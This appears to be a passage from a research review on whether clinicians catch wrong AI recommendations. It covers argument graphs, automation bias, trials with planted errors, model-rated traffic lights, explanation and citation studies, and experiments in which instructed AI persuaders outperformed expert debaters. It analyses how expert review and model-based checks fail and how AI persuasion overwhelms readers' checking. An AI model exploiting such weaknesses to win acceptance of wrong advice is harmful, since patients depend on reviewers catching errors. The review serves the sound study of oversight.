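Argument graphs solve part of this problem. Once the doctor has added an argument and its score, DF-QuAD calculates the result the same way whether she is a professor or a student, and whether she states her view once or insists on it. How much the recommendation changes is predictable, and the record shows which argument changed it.

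But DF-QuAD always accepts a mistaken expert's argument at the score she gives it, whereas a chatbot sometimes resists. In the earlier example, a drug has a final strength of 0.60. If a doctor adds a false objection and scores it 0.9, the drug's strength falls to 0.42 and the system stops recommending it, even though it is the right drug. If she had been less sure and scored the objection 0.4, the strength would have fallen only to 0.52 and the system would still have recommended the drug. The result therefore depends on how confident she is, even when she is wrong.

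The system could have a language model score the doctor's argument instead, but the model might give it a high score because a doctor wrote it. It would be better to hide who wrote the argument and ask for a source, so that the model or a colleague could assess it on its merits. Because telling the model to ignore what the doctor has written is evidently not enough, the system should also produce its own recommendation before it receives the doctor's view, and keep that version displayed beside the edited one.

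These precautions would work less well for facts about the case. Neither a model nor a colleague can judge from the text alone whether a patient stopped taking her medicine. The system has to accept the doctor's word or wait for someone to check, and waiting may be dangerous. It could reasonably accept such a fact for the current patient while recording who supplied it and how that person knew.

### The missing trial

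None of the papers that introduced ArgLLMs, ArgEval and GroundWork includes a controlled trial of whether editing an argument graph makes doctors' or lawyers' decisions more accurate. Dejl and colleagues name user studies as possible future work, and Vink and colleagues propose comparative and longer-term studies. Claim 4 is therefore unproven for argument graphs, and the closest evidence comes from systems that combine the expert's and the model's views in other ways.

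A useful trial would give doctors information that the model lacked, for example by having them interview an actor playing the patient. A legal version could let lawyers question a client while the model received only the written file. Researchers would randomly assign participants to edit a graph, type their objections to a chatbot, or simply override the recommendation. Some of the original recommendations would have to be right so that researchers could detect experts making good advice worse.

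Recording whether each edit added a fact about the case, general knowledge or a new weight would show which contributions were worth asking for. If facts about the case accounted for most of the improvement, a short form where the doctor lists what she knows that is missing from the file might work as well as an editable graph and take less of her time.

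## Automation bias and appropriate reliance

An expert can correct a recommendation only if she suspects it is wrong. Claim 5 is that experts notice wrong recommendations instead of deferring to them. Hospitals that keep a "human in the loop" depend on this, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that it does not always happen. The main trials gave doctors ordinary advice without an argument graph, so they measure the deference to wrong advice that a graph would have to prevent.

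### Bias, complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Automation bias means following automated advice without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it leads to. A doctor makes a commission error if she gives a drug because the software wrongly recommended it, and an omission error if she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

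Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. After fifty sound recommendations, a doctor may stop reading the arguments behind the next one. This will usually do no harm, because the next one is probably sound too. Automation bias can affect even a doctor who reads the arguments, if she still gives the software's conclusion too much weight.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whether or not it comes from a machine. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk of bleeding at 10% may settle on 20% after reading an estimate of 30%, even if she thinks 30% is too high. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before judging for themselves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no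 significant difference to doctors' overall scores. These findings are compatible, because deferring to a model that is usually right doesn't lower the average score.

Following a source that is usually right can still be rational. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and she cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. She does best by always following it, even though she will then accept all its errors. An accepted error therefore does not prove bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer standard that compares people's decisions with the best anyone could achieve by combining the person's information with the model's. By that standard, the doctor is at fault only if she had information that should have made her doubt the advice.

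Appropriate reliance is a more demanding goal. It means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Patients need reviewers to do this, but even a careful reviewer can fail.

### Adoption and resistance

Researchers measure appropriate reliance with two rates, which apply only when the expert and the model first disagree and one of them is right:

adoption rate = cases where the expert switched to the model's right answer ÷ cases where the expert was first wrong and the model right

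resistance rate = cases where the expert kept her right answer ÷ cases where the expert was first right and the model wrong

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 70 and a model in 80. Both are right in 60 and both are wrong in 10. Only the model is right in 20, and only the doctor is right in the remaining 10.

A cautious doctor adopts 8 of the 20 right answers (an adoption rate of 40%) and resists 9 of the 10 wrong ones (a resistance rate of 90%). If her decisions stay the same in the cases where she and the model already agreed, she ends up right in 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 cases. A more trusting doctor adopts 16 of the 20 but resists only 5 of the 10, and she ends up right in 81. She is more accurate overall than the cautious doctor, even though her resistance rate is only 50%. However, five of her patients get a wrong decision that she would not have made alone.

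The result depends on how good the model is. A weaker model might be right in only 50 cases, 40 where the doctor is also right and 10 where the doctor is wrong. If the doctor were right in another 30 cases where the model is wrong, the same habits would give the cautious doctor 71 right decisions and the trusting doctor 63. Either doctor would get 70 right alone, so the trusting one would do better without the model.

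*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this trade-off in an experiment. Participants whose explanations included examples had a higher adoption rate than those who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower resistance rate than those who saw no explanation.

Counting how often people agree with a model would miss all this, because someone who agrees may have reached the same answer alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. But the two rates also leave out cases where the doctor and the model make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve.

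The evidence behind these measures comes mostly from people who are not experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. In 20 of the 22, participants also answered before seeing the advice. The two rates require this first answer, but a busy doctor may well read the recommendation before forming an opinion.

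### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of what happens when a language model gives doctors wrong advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences sponsored the trial, which ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

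Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

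| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation. They include the three cases in which the second group was offered sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If both groups did equally well in those three cases, the adjusted loss in the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. On the same assumption, doctors still ranked the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time when offered flawed advice, so many of them evidently noticed the error or never looked at the advice.

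Carelessness about technology is unlikely to explain the result, since these doctors had just spent 20 hours learning about it and could choose whether to use ChatGPT. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it, and an untrained group might have done even worse.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. There is some evidence elsewhere that it can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below what it had been with no recommendations.

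The small number of cases is a bigger problem than the small number of doctors. The intervals exclude zero by a wide margin, but the second group saw errors in only three of six cases, and different errors might have been much easier or harder to spot. The researchers chose the errors, which may not resemble the ones ChatGPT makes on its own.

A model that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic, and it is unclear which way this biases the result. In a clinic, errors would be rarer and so do less total damage. But each one might be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen fifty good recommendations has less reason to check the next than a doctor who has just caught two bad ones. Written cases also leave out the patient, whose answers or appearance might have raised a doctor's suspicions. On the other hand, these doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and no other patients waiting.

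### A traffic light from three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. The researchers randomized 72 doctors, again with AI training. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in both groups.

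The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also received a two-part nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set the doctors' expectations. For the second part, three language models from different families rated the accuracy of each recommendation, and the doctor saw their average rating as a number and as a traffic light.

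Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from such a small intervention, although the interval also includes benefits too small to matter. The two trials used different models and different doctors, so the result does not show that the nudge recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

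The two parts of the nudge always appeared together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so doctors can't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt, and any respectable score would have overstated the model's accuracy in a trial where half the recommendations were wrong.

If the light was responsible, it helped by showing doctors where to look, without giving them arguments about the diagnosis. Designers of argument graphs have put most of their effort into supplying reasons, but a doctor with limited time may benefit more from knowing which of the day's twenty recommendations deserves ten minutes than from getting arguments with every one. An argument graph could do both if other models rated each argument so that the doctor could start with the doubtful ones.

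The obvious danger is that the traffic light marks a wrong recommendation green. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a doctor without the light catches five of the errors. With the light, she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because green reassures her. If the light marks eight of the ten errors red, she catches about seven. If it marks only four red, she catches about four, fewer than the five she catches without it. With these invented numbers, the light helps her catch more errors only if it marks more than half of them red.

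The trial probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to share them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps or falsehoods in training text that the other models were also trained on, and all three may then approve them. Choosing models from different families reduces this risk but can't remove it.

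A red light on a good recommendation also does harm if the doctor rejects advice she should have taken. An average score can't show how often this happened, because it combines gains from resisting bad advice with any losses from rejecting good advice. A further trial should use errors the models make on their own and report results separately for each combination of light and recommendation.

### Errors that nobody planted

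Natural errors differ because doctors often make the same ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor did not see its output.

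The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). These matches can't all be attributed to automation bias, because doctors also reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where its wrong suggestion was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the study can't establish that showing the wrong suggestions did harm.

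Shared errors pose a different problem for expert review, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake as the model sees nothing wrong with its recommendation. More vigilance or a more readable recommendation wouldn't help her much, unless the recommendation contained a fact or an argument she hadn't thought of.

Doctors' average accuracy was higher with the assistant. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favoured the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The company that makes the product is also among the authors' listed affiliations.

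Students showed a similar mix of gains and losses. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses in a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The students who did worst at first improved the most.

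The students also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. A hospital therefore couldn't find harmful advice by asking reviewers how much the software had affected their decisions.

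This was a single teaching case, and some students might have changed their rankings on a second look even without a chatbot. Second-year students also have little knowledge to check the advice against, so the results are a poor guide to how specialists would respond.

### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues studied people with much more experience. Their 28 participants worked with pathology samples professionally, 25 of them as pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI system trained to detect tumour cells. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

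The system and its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest. An assessment counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. An estimate wrongly above that threshold can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation.

Participants made 560 assessments with the AI system's help. In 67 of them, they switched to the system's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments).

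Yet the participants' average error fell when they used the system, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. A hospital that looked only at average error would conclude that the system was helping. It would miss that the experts' switches to the system's side of the threshold did more harm than good.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the system was right, so it does not mean that experts resisted 93% of wrong advice. Some of the 38 changes may also have had little to do with the system, because people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes give estimates on different sides of a threshold. A group that repeated the task without the system would have shown how often this happens.

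Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases.

Anchoring offers a plausible explanation. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

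weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The measure is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. Using a version limited to values between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Experts under time pressure moved further towards the system's estimate, so its larger errors took their own estimates further from the truth.

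Moving about halfway toward the system's estimate is often sensible, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality tends to cancel their errors. It is riskier when a treatment or test depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 25%, and a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees 40% on the screen and settles on 30%, she has rejected the system's answer but still crossed the threshold. She might sincerely report that she used her own judgment. A doctor who edits an argument's score in a graph could be influenced in the same way, lowering the model's 0.9 to 0.7 when she would have chosen 0.4 on a blank form.

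More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in a reviewed decision is poor evidence that the review was independent.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a study of 27 readers by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. The radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

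These drops are far larger than the 7% in pathology, but the figures measure different things. The radiologists' figures cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong, and they count every wrong answer, including any that a reader would have given without the suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which also gave the radiologists a fair reason to trust the product. In both studies, experience reduced deference without eliminating it, so a hospital can't solve the problem by assigning review to senior staff.

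### When experts reject good advice

Rosbach and colleagues also noticed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the suggestions were right. They concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias in their study. Overconfidence can produce this pattern, as can algorithm aversion, a general distrust of software.

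An American trial suggests that doctors can leave much good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model in addition to conventional resources and others conventional resources only. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources.

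Not all of that gap comes from doctors rejecting good answers. Some may have asked the model narrow questions or not asked at all, so they never saw the answer behind its higher score. The trial shows that access to a capable model is not enough, but it doesn't give an adoption rate.

Other doctors have gained far more from a model. LUMS reports that in an earlier trial by the Lahore group, 58 doctors in Pakistan averaged 71% with GPT-4o, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. The American doctors scored 74% without a model, so they may have had less to gain, although the scores are not directly comparable. The Spanish doctors who did worst without the assistant also seemed to benefit most from it, as did the weakest medical students. Doctors who most need the advice may therefore be the most willing to take it and the least able to tell when it is wrong.

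In the Spanish study, the doctor's first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 73 consultations and a wrong one in 29. In at most 16 others, the doctor saw a correct suggestion but put a different diagnosis first. In this group, deference looks like a bigger problem than rejecting correct suggestions, though doctors would have made some of the 29 wrong diagnoses without the suggestion.

Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice call for opposite remedies, so blunt warnings are risky. A banner telling doctors that the software makes mistakes may help them resist bad advice but reduce their use of good advice by as much or more. A hospital that counts only the software errors its doctors accepted would not detect that reduction.

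A test of whether doctors rely appropriately on a model's recommendations would have to use cases with known answers, record what doctors think before they see the recommendation, and make the recommendation wrong about as often as it is in practice. The last condition requires many cases. If the model errs in 5% of cases, a doctor needs 200 test cases to meet ten errors, and she would have got some of those ten wrong without the model. Planting more errors would shorten the test, but doctors would soon become more suspicious than they are at work.

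## How explanations and citations change clinicians' decisions

Software that recommends a drug can also show the doctor the reasons for its recommendation. The designers of argument graphs hope that seeing a bad reason will help her notice a bad recommendation. If it does, claim 5 is more plausible than the trials of unexplained advice suggest. But a reason can also make a bad recommendation more convincing.

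Studies of explanations measure at least three outcomes: how often the doctor agrees with the model, how often her final decision is right, and how often she resists wrong advice. An explanation can raise the first two while lowering the third, just as the trusting doctor in the earlier example was more accurate than the cautious one but resisted fewer wrong answers. A hospital that tracked only agreement and accuracy would not see that its doctors had become less likely to catch the model's errors.

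### Reasons raise agreement more reliably than accuracy

In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), doctors accepted more diagnoses when they saw a language model's explanation. Three experienced Russian-speaking doctors read about 500 lists of patients' complaints, each with a diagnosis, and judged whether the diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. They first judged the diagnoses with a written explanation from GPT-3.5, and later judged nearly all of them again without one. The three doctors accepted 426, 397 and 455 diagnoses with the explanation, and 399, 378 and 414 without it.

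The prompt gave GPT-3.5 the diagnosis a diagnostician had assigned, with an instruction to explain why the complaints matched, so the model's explanations supported a conclusion it had not reached. The diagnoses came from real medical records, so much of the extra agreement may have been justified. The comparison included no diagnoses known to be wrong, so it can't show how the explanations affected accuracy or resistance to wrong diagnoses.

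The doctors also assessed the explanations, and they rarely objected to the same ones. Of 388 explanations for diagnoses that all three doctors accepted, at least one doctor found an error in 115 (30%), but at least two found an error in only 20 (5%). A researcher with medical training then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had rejected and counted invented symptoms 24 times. The doctors' comments mentioned them only 12 times, even though catching one only requires comparing the explanation with a short list of complaints.

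The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice used an image model, an older kind of software than language models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 participants to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure. The model estimated from the chest X-ray whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanation was a heatmap colouring the parts of the X-ray that most affected the estimate.

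The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanatory heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also tested models they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Those predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps did not restore the lost accuracy, even though they marked irrelevant features such as low bone density.

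Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before it can help them. A patch of colour over a rib shows which part of the image mattered, but the clinician has to guess why. A language model's explanation can include the reason in a sentence, so there was some reason to hope that it would help more.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without a language model or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and did not correct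 GPT-4's mistakes.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no model, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% for the first on the list |
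| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one.)

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis. But GPT-4 also gave better diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, which could explain part of the gain. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists scored 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, compared with 77.6% without a model, and the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. That analysis leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most. When Spitzer and colleagues kept all the cases and adjusted for whether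 GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's written reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow its diagnosis, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the full reasoning (30%) as when they saw almost none (25% to 31%). When the diagnosis was right, those who saw the reasoning gave the same diagnosis 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not, so mistakes in the reasoning evidently didn't make them less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. The figures for wrong diagnoses are rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided.

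Reviews of the wider research also find mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Three studies found that explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its wrong advice. Two found that explanations led clinicians to accept more of its correct advice. Most of the research concerned image software. Only three of the 45 studies used language models, two took place in real clinics, and five measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

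A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more encouraging results. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, and explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33. But many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received both an AI prediction and its explanation. In one of the review's examples, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included an explanation. The prediction alone might have produced most of that gain.

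*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a comparison in which researchers varied whether the recommendations were correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who did not. So explanations can help clinicians judge which recommendations to follow, as well as increase agreement, but they don't do so dependably.

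Meta-analyses from 2026 address the broader question of whether language models help clinicians. As summarised by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, they show that clinicians with a model do better on average on several diagnostic measures, but the effects vary widely and the risk of publication bias is substantial. Those averages combine cases of good and bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays with a heatmap and an AI verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

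### What citations did to dermatologists' decisions

Unlike a written explanation, a citation gives the doctor a source to read. Hospitals and software companies often treat this as the main protection against a language model's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested how doctors use citations in practice, and its results are directly relevant to argument graphs that cite a guideline or trial for each argument.

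The researchers built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if not, and then answers with citations. In the study, the open model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 43 of whom had completed specialist training.

Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer, which the researchers had told them to do regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer. The researchers had used another prompt to highlight the relevant sentences in each passage, and they hid the names of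 the guidelines and the textbook so that a famous title would not influence the ratings.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Overall, the adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate 64.6%, so they were clearly not following CORA blindly. The picture changes when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

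| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

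These two resistance rates come from very few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether the citations caused it. Each physician judged whether a citation was supportive after seeing CORA's answer; the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who had begun to doubt her own answer might have been more willing to judge a citation supportive than one who was sure of hers. The wrong answers with plausible citations may also have belonged to harder questions, on which physicians would have been easier to sway even without a citation.

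Giving weight to a citation that seemed supportive was not foolish either. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the left-hand column, so always switching to its answer would have given the physicians 121 right answers instead of 101. Even when no citation seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, while the physicians' final answers were right in 40. Across the whole table, the physicians did not take good advice 61 times and gave in to bad advice 17 times. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians it was assisting.

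On accuracy alone, the doctors' bigger problem was that they were too reluctant to change their answers. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's errors should worry more about the 17 cases in which a doctor had the right answer and abandoned it because of the evidence she read.

The study had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations and no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, so its results don't show that the citations caused the 11.8-point gain. It also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it retrieved as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Having to rate every passage before moving on probably made the physicians more careful than they would be at work. In a clinic, a doctor can glance at a citation to a guideline she respects and move on without reading the passage.

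Earlier research cited by the CORA researchers suggests that a citation reassures some people whatever it contains. In one experiment, non-experts reported more trust in a model's answers when they came with citations, even when the citations were chosen at random. To find out how far physicians do the same, the CORA researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

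### When checking a reason is worth the effort

A model's reason for a recommendation helps a doctor when checking it takes less work than solving the case herself. Suppose a model recommends a lower dose because this morning's blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. She can open the result in a few seconds, and if it shows normal kidneys, she knows that something is wrong with the recommendation. But if the model's reason is that the overall picture fits an autoimmune disease, she has to diagnose the patient herself to check it. If she is short of time, she can only judge whether the reason sounds right, which is a weak check because language models are very good at writing plausible text.

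To be useful, a check must also give different results for right and wrong recommendations. CORA's citations were quick to read but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply that CORA answered 168 correctly and 24 incorrectly. A majority of the physicians found a supporting citation for 143 of the 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46%).

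Nearly half the wrong answers pass this check, so passing it doesn't justify much confidence. Before looking at the citations, a physician could have put the chance that CORA was right at 87.5%. A supporting citation should have raised that to about 93%, and the lack of one should have lowered it to about 66%. The lack of support was therefore more informative, which fits how well the physicians resisted CORA's answers when they found none. The CORA researchers think the physicians went wrong because a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The physicians had checked whether the passage was relevant, which takes less effort than checking whether it proved the answer.

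Even an easy, informative check is useless if nobody does it. The doctors in the study by Umerenkov and colleagues could have caught every invented symptom by rereading the patient's complaints. The heatmaps in the Michigan study highlighted bone when the question was about lungs. So designers can't assume that clinicians will catch an error just because it is in plain view.

In principle, checking works better when the doctor gets useful evidence and has to reach the answer herself. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a board-certified radiologist answered questions much more accurately with the passages the software retrieved than without them. This was one radiologist answering test questions, so it shows only that the approach can work.

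Some explanations persuade without offering anything to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared bare predictions with several styles of explanation. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. They were also much slower with the most persuasive style, so a hospital couldn't assume that a doctor who spends longer on an explanation is examining it critically.

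*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without making participants measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, so the gain may depend on the AI usually being right.

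*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well language models persuade when asked to, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned more if they did well. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

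The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions being coached on how it had beaten them. The AI can add claims in almost no time, but a reader needs time to check each one, so the more claims she receives, the smaller the share she can check.

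The participants were not doctors judging patients. They were considering political questions with no agreed right answer, and the researchers had instructed the AI to change their minds, which hospital software should not do. Knowing more about the issue offered a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore do not estimate how far a model could mislead a specialist, but their results make it hard to believe that a well-argued recommendation is harmless as long as its reader is clever.

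### Arguments on both sides

Most of the explanations in these studies supported the model's own answer. An argument graph also includes the case against that answer, which might be what a reviewer needs. If the model recommends drug X but also writes that X is dangerous for patients who take blood thinners, the reviewer can quickly check whether the patient takes them and, if so, may have reason to reject the recommendation.

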